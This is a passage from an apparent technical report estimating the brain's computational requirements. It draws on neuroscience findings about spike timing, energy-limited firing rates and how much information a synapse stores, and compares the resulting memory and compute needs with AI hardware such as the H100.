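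*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* found less evidence of order in 1,415 neurons from patients who had learned a story. Neurons that responded to the people and objects in the story became active together again during deep sleep, but their order didn't match the story's. Their spikes were close enough together to change the strength of synapses, which is one way a brain could use timing without any neuron having to recognise a pattern. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one study used a repeated sequence of images and the other a story.

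Neither study altered spike timing, so neither tests whether the human cortex uses millisecond timing. A sequence also keeps its order when each spike moves by a few milliseconds, if the gaps between spikes are longer than that. *Focal seizures induce spatiotemporally organized spiking activity in the human cortex*, also from 2024, describes sequences as a possible way to make rate codes more efficient, not as a replacement for them.

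Recent work in animals suggests that the choice between rates and exact times may also be too narrow. *Thalamocortical bursts encode reward contingencies and drive associative learning* (Heimburg, Saluti and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from mice as they learned to tell stimuli apart. Some neurons came to encode the rules of the task by whether they fired in bursts, groups of spikes in quick succession. A spike count over a long window could miss this, because four spikes in a burst and four spread over a second give the same total. But a model could capture it without placing each spike to the nearest millisecond.

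I think the evidence that the nervous system uses millisecond spike timing is strong for muscles and specialised hearing circuits, moderate for the auditory cortex of rats, and weak for the human cortex.

### What exact timing costs

If the brain depends on millisecond timing, a model has to reproduce it. Simulations usually do this by updating every synapse once per millisecond, which takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Counting only synaptic events, at one FLOP each, gives 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. For the same number of synapses, the time-step figure is 1,000 times the event figure at one spike per second and 10,000 times at 0.1 spikes per second, because nearly all the updates happen when no spike has arrived and add nothing. These empty updates result more from how the simulation is organised than from how precise the spikes are.

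A simulation can instead label each spike with its time, which takes about 10 bits at a precision of one millisecond. When a spike arrives, the computer updates the receiving neuron's state to account for the time since its last input, then adds the effect of the new spike. Suppose the neuron's voltage decays towards its resting level with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The last input left it 5 millivolts above rest, and the next arrives 7 milliseconds later. The computer multiplies 5 by e^(−7/20), which gives 3.5 millivolts, and adds the effect of the new spike, without stepping through the 7 milliseconds in between. The calculation would take just as long if the gap were 7.001 milliseconds.

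This requires a subtraction, a division, an exponential, a multiplication, an addition and a comparison with the threshold. If the exponential takes 10 FLOPs, which is what Carlsmith allows for a nonlinear function, the total is 15 FLOPs per event, within his range of 1 to 100. For the whole brain, that is 1.5e14 to 1.5e16 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith notes that a 2009 brain simulator by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues used a compromise, updating each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike arrived. A simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond to simulate. For 1e11 neurons, that is 5e14 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s, and the synaptic events add at most another 1e15 FLOP/s.

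The table shows how the compute each method needs grows as the timing gets finer, assuming the compute per update stays the same.

| Method | 1 millisecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | 1e17 to 1e18 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e20 to 1e21 |
| Update every neuron at every step, synapses only on events | 5e14 to 2.3e15 | 5e15 to 1.4e16 | 5e17 to 1.3e18 |
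| Update only on events, with time stamps | 1.5e14 to 1.5e16 | 1.5e14 to 1.5e16 | 1.5e14 to 1.5e16 |
| Bits per time stamp (within one second) | 10 | 13 | 20 |

Making spike times a thousand times more precise takes a thousand times more compute with time steps, but only 10 more bits per spike with time stamps. Millisecond timing doesn't have to take more compute than rate coding. A model that updated a rate at every synapse ten times a second would require 2e15 to 2e16 FLOP/s, as calculated earlier for the rate models, which is more than the compromise method needs.

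Simple neuron models can predict spike times under some conditions. Carlsmith lists one that predicted 96% of the spikes of a much more detailed model to within 2 milliseconds. In a review he cites, simple models given a fluctuating current predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of real pyramidal cells, the most common type in the cortex. However, as in Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment, the current in these tests usually goes straight into the cell body, bypassing any processing in the dendrites.

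Today's hardware is a more practical obstacle. Chips built for artificial networks are fast because they do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, and often multiply by zero rather than skip it. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain, and notes that some new chips avoid it. A forecaster who expects brain-like models to run on chips that can't skip zeros should use a figure closer to the time-step estimate, at least for models of individual spikes.

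### When time steps are unavoidable

Time stamps work in the example because the voltage decays between spikes according to a formula, so the computer can jump straight to the next event. A model would have to take small steps if its state kept changing in a way that no formula could predict.

The NMDA receptor, a type of channel found at many synapses, is a possible example. It responds slowly, and the current through it depends on the local voltage, which other synapses constantly change. Carlsmith reports that one expert stressed the complications these receptors add, while two others thought that models could summarise the changing flow of ions at a synapse fairly easily or leave it out.

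Even then, the model needs small time steps only while the effect of a spike lasts. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs per event for a 20-millisecond response, or 2 FLOPs per millisecond. At that rate, a 100-millisecond response would take 200 FLOPs per event, for a total of 2e15 to 2e17 FLOP/s. The model would need as much compute as one that updates every synapse all the time only if each response lasted until the next spike arrived, which would be one second at one spike per second and ten seconds at 0.1 spikes per second.

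Learning might involve states that last this long, since a synapse may keep a trace of recent activity for seconds or more. But if the trace simply fades, a formula can update it at the next spike, as with the voltage. If it changes slowly in response to something else, such as a chemical signal, the model can update it infrequently. Updating every synapse once a second, at one FLOP per update, would take only 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s.

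More seriously, the neuron's dendrites may compute continuously, with many parts of the tree influencing one another between spikes. In that case, the compute needed to simulate the neuron would depend on how many parts a model has to track and how often, and would be hard to estimate from the precision of its output spikes.

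## What the brain's energy budget says about firing rates

If a model computes only when spikes arrive, the compute it needs grows in proportion to how often neurons fire. Nobody can record from every neuron in a human brain, but every spike uses energy, and scanners can measure how much energy the brain consumes. Dividing the energy available for spikes by the energy one spike uses gives an estimate of the average firing rate.

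The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). It gets this energy from ATP, a molecule that cells make from glucose and oxygen. Neurons use much of their ATP to pump out the sodium ions that rush in when they fire or receive an input. The pumps use one ATP molecule for every three ions.

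### From glucose to 0.16 spikes per second

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, turned the energy use of the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, into a firing rate:

1. A gram of cortex uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP. The whole cortex, which weighs 475 grams, therefore uses 3.4e21 ATP per minute.
2. A drug that blocks the pumps cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7e21.
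3. Silent cells also need their pumps, to maintain the voltage across their membranes. This takes 1.3e21 and leaves 3.9e20 for spikes.
4. One spike costs 2.4e9 ATP, of which 2.2e9 goes to the pumps.
5. The cortex has 1.9e10 neurons.

3.9e20 ÷ 60 seconds ÷ 2.2e9 ATP per spike ÷ 1.9e10 neurons = 0.16 spikes per second

On this estimate, the average cortical neuron fires about once every six seconds. Lennie estimated the energy used per spike by scaling up figures for rats to the size of human neurons. About 52% of that energy goes to the currents that the spike triggers in receiving neurons, 39% to the spike itself, and 9% to releasing and recycling transmitter chemicals. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats the use of both 2.4e9 and 2.2e9 ATP molecules per spike as a small mistake, but the difference matches the 9% of energy that ion pumps don't use.

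The estimate of 0.16 spikes per second is sensitive to its inputs because it is the difference between two large numbers of similar size. If the pumps used 40% of the energy instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02, and if they used 60% it would rise to 0.30. Lennie also combined several generous assumptions, including a larger glucose supply, a larger share for the pumps and less reliable synapses, and got 0.94 spikes per second.

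The case against much higher rates holds without the subtraction. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. At an average of 100, it would use 79 times its normal energy, or about seven times what the body uses, since the cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's energy and the brain for 20% of the body's.

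AI Impacts was not confident in the scaling from rats to humans, but noted that even if the cortex spent essentially all its energy on spikes, Lennie's estimate would be too low by only a factor of eight. It concluded that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

### Later budgets and a higher human rate

Lennie's figure for the energy used per spike came from a rodent budget by Attwell and Laughlin (2001), *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They worked in the opposite direction, assuming a firing rate and adding up the energy it would require. Spikes accounted for 47% of the signalling energy, their effects on receiving neurons for 34%, and resting voltages for 13%. The BioNumbers entry *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* lists the assumed rate as 4 spikes per second and the energy used as about 7.1e8 ATP per spike, less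 than a third of Lennie's human figure.

These two figures allow a rough check on the human firing rate. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A rat neuron firing four times per second uses 2.85e9 ATP per second on spikes. A human neuron using the same amount could fire 1.2 times per second. The true rate would probably be lower, because Lennie estimates that a human neuron uses 2.6 times as much energy as a rat neuron to maintain its resting voltage.

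Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the rat budget after experiments showed that mammalian spikes use less energy than researchers had assumed. The older calculation multiplied the minimum sodium flow by four, a value from the squid giant axon. The factor for mammalian cortical neurons is about 1.24. This correction reduced the estimated energy used by the spike itself by 69% and made the receiving side of synapses the largest energy use, at half of all signalling energy. Applying the same correction to Lennie's calculation raises his estimated firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second.

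Howarth and colleagues kept the assumption of 4 spikes per second, so their budget isn't evidence about how often human neurons fire. Its predicted total, 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, is below the 33 to 50 that other researchers measured in rats. Howarth and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to uncertainty about "housekeeping", the energy cells spend on tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins.

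*Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2018) estimates a firing rate of about 1.2 spikes per second in the awake human cortex, about a quarter of the rat's rate. The estimate combines measurements of glucose use with an energy budget built from the properties of individual cells. In that budget, signalling takes about 70% of the cortex's energy.

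This result doesn't fit Lennie's figure of 2.4e9 ATP per spike, at which 1.25 spikes per second would use the cortex's entire energy supply. Yu and colleagues must have assumed less energy per spike, a larger supply or both. The newer measurements of sodium flow support a lower energy per spike. *In vivo neuropil density from anatomical MRI and machine learning* (Akif, Staib and colleagues, 2024) later mapped energy use across the brain and also gave a cortical average of around 1.2 spikes per second. Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

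| Budget | Species | Spikes per second | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin | Rodents | 4 | Assumed |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rats | 4 | Assumed |
| Lennie | Humans | 0.16, or 0.94 with generous inputs | Energy left over for spikes |
| Yu and colleagues | Humans | About 1.2 | Measured metabolism and a cell-by-cell budget |

### The cells that electrodes miss

Recordings often show higher rates. Lennie notes that neurons in monkeys performing a task can briefly fire up to 100 times a second, and Howarth and colleagues cite averages in rodent barrel cortex of 3.8 spikes per second during sleep and 7.8 while running. But the usual recording method favours active cells. An experimenter pushes a metal electrode through the cortex until it picks up spikes, so silent neurons go unnoticed. The review *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*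 points out that hundreds of neurons lie close enough to the electrode's tip to detect. If most of them fired often, experimenters would not need to move the electrode around to find spikes.

If 90 of 100 neurons are silent and the other ten fire five times a second, the average rate is 0.5 spikes per second, but recording only the active cells would give an average of five.

A glass pipette pressed against a cell avoids this problem, because the experimenter can tell the cell is there even when it doesn't fire. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* describes such recordings in rats. A typical sound drove only about 5% of the neurons to a high firing rate. AI Impacts cites a study of rat cortex in which single neurons fired spontaneously less than 0.1 times a second, and another estimate that at least 90% of neurons are silent.

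The evidence for silent cells is also strong in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal region. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports that 163 of 190 recordings, or 86%, came from neurons that were silent while rats explored. Injecting current readily made the silent cells fire, so they were not dead or damaged. However, a cell that is silent for a few minutes in one arena may fire in another, and this region may be quieter than the neocortex.

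Lennie's figures also imply that few neurons can be very active at once. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for only 1 neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent. In the visual cortex, glucose use rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to viewing a flickering pattern. That increase would supply enough energy for strong signals in about 1 neuron in 63.

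The animal recordings make low average firing rates in the human cortex more plausible. But if rat neurons average well below 4 spikes per second, the rodent budgets overestimate the energy spent on spikes, and other processes must use the difference.

### A limit on synaptic events

The standard formula multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, and energy limits this product more directly than it limits either term. A neuron with more synapses triggers more currents with each spike, so each spike uses more energy and the neuron must fire less often to stay within the same energy budget. In Lennie's calculation, doubling the number of synapses per neuron lowers the firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.10 spikes per second, so the number of synaptic events rises by less than 30%.

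The limit can be calculated from the cost of a single release of transmitter:

1. **Cost per release.** Lennie's average neuron has 17,500 synapses, half of which fail to release transmitter after a given spike. One spike therefore causes 8,750 releases. The resulting currents cost 1.2e9 ATP, or about 1.4e5 per release. Releasing and recycling the transmitter adds 2.3e4, for a total of 1.6e5.
2. **Energy for synapses.** The cortex uses 5.7e19 ATP per second. Howarth and colleagues assign 44% of the rat cortex's energy to synapses. The same share of the human supply is 2.5e19.
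3. **Releases.** 2.5e19 ÷ 1.6e5 = 1.6e14 per second.
4. **Events.** Since half of the arriving spikes release nothing, 1.6e14 ÷ 0.5 = 3e14 synaptic events per second.

The 44% share for synapses is probably too high for humans. Lennie's budget leaves only about 7% for synapses, which gives 5e13 events per second. Dividing both results by the cortex's share of the whole brain, which is also 44%, gives about 1e14 to 7e14 events per second for the whole brain. On a log scale, this is in the upper half of the 1e13 to 1e15 range that Carlsmith uses.

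The least certain input is the chance that a spike releases transmitter. At 10%, the value that Nolte and colleagues estimated for one type of synapse, the last step gives 1.6e15 events per second in the cortex. But that would require about 9e10 spikes per second, and those spikes would use another 45% of the cortex's energy. If spikes and synapses together can use no more than the 60% that Howarth and colleagues assign to them, the limit is about 1e15 events per second.

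The brain's energy supply can therefore support both ends of Carlsmith's range, but the top is close to the limit. His highest value combines 1e15 synapses with one spike per second, and the limit makes it unlikely that both are true. A model might also skip the spikes that release no neurotransmitter. It would then need to process only the releases, at most 1.6e14 per second in the cortex under the 44% assumption.

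The argument is harder to extend to the rest of the brain. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and most of them are tiny granule cells with about four excitatory inputs each. Howarth and colleagues calculate that the rat's cerebellar cortex spends 54% of its signalling energy on maintaining resting voltages. Doubling the firing rate of its granule cells would raise total signalling energy by only 17%, so the energy budget only weakly constrains estimates of how often they fire. But these cells have so few inputs that a large error in their estimated rate would add few synaptic events.

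### Energy per bit

Energy also limits how the brain sends information. Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson (1998) combined measurements of energy use and information in the blowfly's retina. They estimated that passing one bit across a chemical synapse uses about 1e4 ATP molecules, and that sending it as an electrical signal within a cell uses 1e6 to 1e7. Both estimates are far above the physical minimum.

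A neuron that fires rarely can send more bits per spike, as the ceiling formula for H1 showed, but it still uses energy to maintain its resting voltage. The table combines that formula, at a precision of 1 millisecond, with Lennie's figures for the energy used by spikes and resting voltage. The table leaves out noise and the energy used for housekeeping.

| Spikes per second | Most bits per second | ATP per second | ATP per bit |
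|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.2 | 1.2e9 | 5.5e8 |
| 2 | 21 | 5.7e9 | 2.7e8 |
| 100 | 480 | 2.4e11 | 5.1e8 |

Neurons use the least energy per bit at about two spikes per second. But energy per bit varies by only a factor of two across the table, so efficiency alone is a weak reason for neurons to fire as rarely as Lennie estimated. The brain's limited energy supply is a much stronger reason, because a neuron firing 100 times a second uses about 200 times as much energy as one firing 0.16 times a second.

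Experiments on synapses give better evidence that the brain economises. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier work on the synapses that relay signals from the retina to the thalamus. Larger currents would have transmitted more information, but currents of the natural size transmitted the most per unit of energy. The paper adds that the same principle could explain why cortical synapses release transmitter so unreliably.

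Neurons can also change how much energy they spend on precision. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues fed male mice less for two to three weeks, until they weighed 85% of normal. They then let the mice eat their fill, so that short-term hunger wouldn't affect the results, and recorded from the visual cortex while the animals watched films of natural scenes. The excitatory currents entering each neuron and the ATP needed to reverse them were both 29% smaller than in well-fed mice.

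The neurons still fired as often as before. Their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to threshold, and a given current changed the voltage by 22% more. These changes also let random fluctuations trigger spikes more easily. Each neuron responded to a range of line angles 32% wider than normal, and the mice were worse at telling similar images apart. Leptin, a hormone produced by fat tissue, restored the precision. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that the response to food restriction differs between males and females.

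The experiment shows that two brains can fire at the same rate but use different amounts of energy. This has little effect on the rate estimate, since a 29% saving on synaptic currents would lower Lennie's figure for the energy used per spike by only about 15%. It matters more for rate coding, because well-fed mice would have little reason to spend energy on precision beyond a rough average if that precision had no value to them.

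William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) divided the energy used by the human cortex between communication, meaning spikes and the release of transmitter, and computation, meaning how a neuron combines its inputs. Communication used about 35 times as much energy as computation (3.5 watts versus 0.1). Paul Christiano's argument from the brain's communication traffic assumed a roughly even split. The ratio depends heavily on how researchers account for synapses. Howarth and colleagues, for example, assign half of all signalling energy in the rat cortex to the receiving side of synapses.

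The brain may compute a lot even if it spends only a small share of its energy on computation. Computer chips can likewise perform many additions while spending little of their energy on them. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much.

### What lower firing rates do to the compute figure

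The 100 signals per second in Bostrom's estimate is reasonable for a busy neuron at its peak but too high for the average neuron. It is 100 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, about 80 times the 1.2 estimated by Yu and colleagues, and about 600 times Lennie's 0.16. Bostrom's total of 2.5e17 operations per second falls to 3e15 with Yu and colleagues' rate and to 4e14 with Lennie's.

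The evidence that neurons average far fewer than 100 spikes per second is strong, because the body could not supply the energy for that rate. The evidence for any particular value between 0.16 and 1.2 is much weaker, and the compute estimate differs by a factor of about eight between the two ends of that range. Carlsmith's upper value of one spike per second is slightly below the estimate by Yu and colleagues, so it is also plausible as a central value.

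A lower firing rate reduces compute only for models that count synaptic events, not for simulations that update every synapse at every time step.

The brain's total energy use hardly changes with ordinary mental activity, so when one region becomes more active, others probably have to do less. A computer needs enough capacity for the brain's busiest moments, but if it could move capacity between regions as the brain shifts its activity, it would need little more than the average.

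## How many strengths a synapse can hold

A model with one connection per synapse has to store a strength for each. The more distinct strengths a synapse can hold, the more memory the model needs and the more precise its arithmetic must be. Nobody can measure the electrical effect of thousands of individual synapses in living tissue, but electron microscopes can show their size, and larger synapses tend to be stronger.

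### Pairs of synapses with the same history

If a synapse's past activity determines its strength, two synapses with the same past should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets strengths. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found such pairs in the rat hippocampus, where an axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes, and the same neuron responds.

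A reconstructed block of tissue 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres contained 449 synapses, most of them on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from a dendrite. The volume of a spine's head varied by a factor of 60, but when one axon formed a pair of synapses on the same dendrite, the two spine heads were nearly the same size. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3% of the mean, and small pairs matched as closely as large ones. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites differed by 39% and were no more alike than synapses paired at random.

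The researchers converted the 8.3% into bits as follows:

1. Assume that synapses meant to have the same size scatter around it by 8.3%.
2. Choose a series of sizes far enough apart that an ideal observer could assign a synapse to the right one 69% of the time, a common criterion in experiments on perception. Each size is then about 1.17 times the one before.
3. Count how many such steps fit into a 60-fold range: log(60) ÷ log(1.17) ≈ 26.
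4. Take the logarithm: log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

The 69% criterion is lenient. Requiring the observer to be right 95% of the time would leave 14 or 15 sizes, or about 3.9 bits. Even that is more than the earlier estimate. Neuroscience News reports that neuroscientists had thought a synapse in the hippocampus stored only one or two bits.

### Why 4.7 bits may be too high

Bartol and colleagues measured the size of synapses rather than their strength. Head volume is a reasonable stand-in for strength because it correlates closely with the area of the receiving surface and with the number of vesicles (packets of transmitter) waiting to be released. But they cite recordings from the neocortex in which the probability of release also matched between synapses joining the same two cells, and say their own estimate of the variability is ten times lower than the one from those recordings. The electrical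 effect could therefore be much less precise than the anatomy.

The sample was also small, at 17 pairs from three animals. In eight of the pairs, both synapses came from a single swelling of the axon and may have drawn on the same supply of vesicles, which could make them similar regardless of their history. The researchers left out one swelling that fed three synapses, where the middle spine was larger than its neighbours, but they say that including it would have changed little.

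The precision also takes time to achieve. If a spike releases transmitter with probability p, the number of spikes a synapse must average over to reduce the variation to 8.3% is

spikes needed = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

This gives 145 spikes if p is 0.5 and 1,306 if p is 0.1, which take 2.4 and 21.8 minutes at one spike per second. At 0.16 spikes per second, Lennie's estimate for the human cortex, they would take 15 minutes and more than two hours. Bartol and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, an enzyme in the spine that adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

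Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block of tissue, which contains 10 of the pairs. The original method depends heavily on the largest and smallest spines, so adding one very large spine from an older data set would have raised the count from 26 sizes to 39. The new method sorts all 288 spine heads into bins and counts the bins that aren't empty. It found 24 sizes, with an uncertainty of about 5, and the same large spine would have added only one. The entropy of the sizes was 4.1 bits, close to the 4.6 bits that 24 equally common sizes would have.

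Samavat and colleagues give the variation within pairs as 12%, not 8.3%, probably because their formula for the standard deviation gives a value √2 times as large for a pair. With 12%, the 2015 calculation gives about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits, so the correction makes little difference.

A larger problem is that 4.1 bits is a total entropy, from which the noise still has to be subtracted, as with the fly neuron's spikes. Samavat and colleagues set the width of their bins equal to the median difference within pairs, so about half the pairs differ by more than a bin. The same history would often put two synapses in different bins, and some of the 4.1 bits must be noise. If sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the remainder is roughly

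information ≈ log2(variation between unrelated synapses / variation within pairs)

For the hippocampal data this is log2(0.39 / 0.083), or 2.2 bits.

### Other regions, lower numbers

The distinction matters most for the dentate gyrus, where most recorded cells were silent while rats explored. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the 2015 method there. In two rats, they stimulated one side of the brain with rapid pulses that strengthen synapses for a long time, then examined the tissue 30 minutes later. Synapses had 6.5 distinguishable sizes (2.7 bits) on the unstimulated side and 12.9 (3.7 bits) on the stimulated side. The preprint *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) found 2 and 3 bits,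 respectively, with the newer method.

But on the unstimulated side, paired synapses differed by 46%, the same as synapses paired at random, so their sizes showed no sign of a shared history. The method still gave 2.7 bits, because it compares the typical difference within pairs with the whole range of sizes, whereas the formula above gives zero.

The lowest estimate comes from the mouse visual cortex. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner et al., 2022) mapped 1,960 synapses between cells of one type and found 160 connections made of exactly two synapses, often on different branches. A two-state variable, small or large, plus a graded one best described a synapse's size. Within a pair, the two synapses were usually in the same state, but their graded parts were uncorrelated, so only the two-state part reflected the cells' shared history.

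A synapse with two states can hold at most 1 bit. The states disagreed in 18% of the connections, the rate expected if each synapse independently ended up in the wrong state 10% of the time. That error rate would reduce the information to about half a bit.

| Tissue | Measured by | Distinguishable sizes | Bits by counting sizes | Bits after subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus, area CA1 | Bartol and colleagues | 26 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
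| Rat dentate gyrus | Bromer and colleagues | 6.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Rat dentate gyrus, stimulated | Bromer and colleagues | 12.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Mouse visual cortex | Dorkenwald and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The values in the last column are rough, and each rests on few pairs or one animal. The two cortical states disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues added synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the block, perhaps because that mixes several types of cell. They suspect that much of the graded variation comes from random fluctuations, which continue even when drugs block neural activity. But it could also reflect activity in one part of a dendrite, and would then be stored information too. The two synapses in each hippocampal pair lay within a few micrometres of each other and shared such local conditions, while those in half of the cortical pairs were more than 46 micrometres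 apart.

### What a single spike delivers

How precisely a synapse's strength is set is a separate question from how much information one spike transmits through it. *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons* (Zador, 1998) argues that synapses are probably the main bottleneck in cortical signalling, because the cell body can time spikes to within a few milliseconds while the synapses that drive it often fail to transmit.

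If a synapse releases transmitter for one spike in ten, the receiving neuron gets no signal from the other nine. Whether a given spike succeeds has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so one spike can't convey more than that about the synapse's strength, apart from any information in the size of a successful response. A neuron could recover 4.7 bits only by averaging over many spikes.

In *The information efficacy of a synapse*, London, Schreibman and colleagues (2002) simulated a neuron with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory synapses and measured how much the spikes arriving at one synapse revealed about the spikes the neuron fired. A synapse that raised the voltage by about 2.4 millivolts transmitted 0.5 to 2 bits per second, depending on how much charge it delivered. It received 10 spikes per second, so each spike contributed 0.05 to 0.2 bits.

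Real synapses usually contribute less than the simulated ones, which were strong and never failed. de Kock and Feldmeyer (2023), in *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*, reviewed recordings from rodents, monkeys and people and found that a typical connection between two excitatory neurons raises the voltage by only 0.5 millivolts. In the simulations, weak synapses transmitted almost no information.

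Several synapses together do much better, according to *Detecting and Estimating Signals over Noisy and Unreliable Synapses* (2000). If each releases transmitter for 30% of spikes, at least one of five will release it for 83% of spikes. But 89% of the connections that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped had only one synapse, though some of these may have had more outside the block.

Human synapses may fail less often than rodent synapses. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) found an average of 6.2 release sites per synapse onto a type of inhibitory cell in humans, against 1.6 in rats. If every site had a 10% chance of releasing a vesicle, a spike would release at least one vesicle 48% of the time in humans and 16% in rats. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a recent review,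 also describes connections between excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the human cortex as substantially reliable.

Some synaptic failure may save energy. In the models of *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004), the information transmitted per released vesicle can rise as failures become more common.

Precise strengths may still be useful. A neuron adds up thousands of inputs, so a synapse's average effect can matter even if it can't be determined from any single event.

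### Memory

At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses take up

1e14 to 1e15 × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 59 to 590 terabytes

At 1 bit per synapse, the total would be 13 to 125 terabytes.

This is the space needed to copy the strengths, not the amount a person can remember. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper bound on memory capacity, because a network also has to retrieve what it stores. In the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, N neurons joined by about N² connections can store about 0.14 × N patterns of N bits each. That is about 0.14 bits per connection, however precise the strengths are. At this rate, the brain's synapses would hold 2 to 18 terabytes of retrievable patterns.

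Finer strengths may not add much storage. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that synapses limited to a few strengths can store about as much as synapses with unlimited, continuous strengths, as long as the number of synapses per neuron is below a critical value, which is comparable to the number in real neurons. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) extends the theory from single synapses to pairs and larger groups, which matters because a memory is usually spread over many synapses.

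A computer also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Christiano estimated that a neuron can reach about 10 million others, and picking one of 10 million takes 23 bits, five times as many as storing the strength. Listing every connection this way would raise the lower estimate from 59 to about 350 terabytes. A model with regular wiring could avoid most of that extra storage.

### Precision

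A computer could store 4.7 bits in a 5-bit number. The 26 sizes are a constant percentage apart, so they suit a floating point format, where the gaps between numbers also grow with the numbers. With three bits for the exponent and two for the fraction, neighbouring values are 14% to 25% apart, and about 24 of them cover a 60-fold range. Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits is therefore more than enough for the strengths. Summing them can take more bits, about 18 for an exact sum of 10,000 five-bit numbers, but AI chips already add in higher precision than they multiply.

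Lower precision saves on each operation, not on their number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2e15 on 8-bit numbers. Its B200, announced in 2024, reaches about 1e16 with 4-bit numbers. A brain compute figure of 1e15 FLOP/s would take a whole H100 at 16 bits and half of one at 8 bits. That is a small saving beside a range that covers four orders of magnitude. (Precision has a larger effect on the energy an analogue device needs to multiply.)

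The match between 4.7 bits and the 5 bits in Bostrom's estimate is a coincidence and doesn't justify his factor of 5, because a synapse with 26 possible strengths still needs only one addition per spike.

### Memory runs out before arithmetic

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 3.4e12 bytes from it per second. The table shows how many H100s a model would need to meet each of its requirements, assuming 4.7 bits per strength, 8-bit arithmetic and Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second.

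| Requirement | Amount | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Store the strengths | 59 to 590 terabytes | 740 to 7,400 |
| Fetch one strength for each event | 5.9e12 to 5.9e14 bytes per second | 2 to 180 |
| 1 FLOP per event | 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s | Less than 1 |
| 100 FLOPs per event | 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s | 1 to 50 |

Storing the synaptic strengths takes far more chips than doing the arithmetic. With the lower number of synapses, arithmetic would need more chips only if the brain compute figure were above about 1.5e18 FLOP/s. Even at half a bit per synapse, storage would take 80 to 800 chips. With the B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, storing the strengths would take 310 to 3,100 chips, while the arithmetic would take 10 even at 1e17 FLOP/s.

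The imbalance matters less to someone who runs many copies of the same model. The 740 H100s that hold one set of strengths can perform 1.5e18 operations per second, enough for about 1,500 copies at 1e15 FLOP/s each. The copies can share the strengths only if they don't learn separately.

A model that performs the same tasks as the brain may not need a weight for every synapse. The largest AI models whose size is public have around 1e12 weights, one for every 100 to 1,000 synapses in the human brain.

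### Learning and hidden variables

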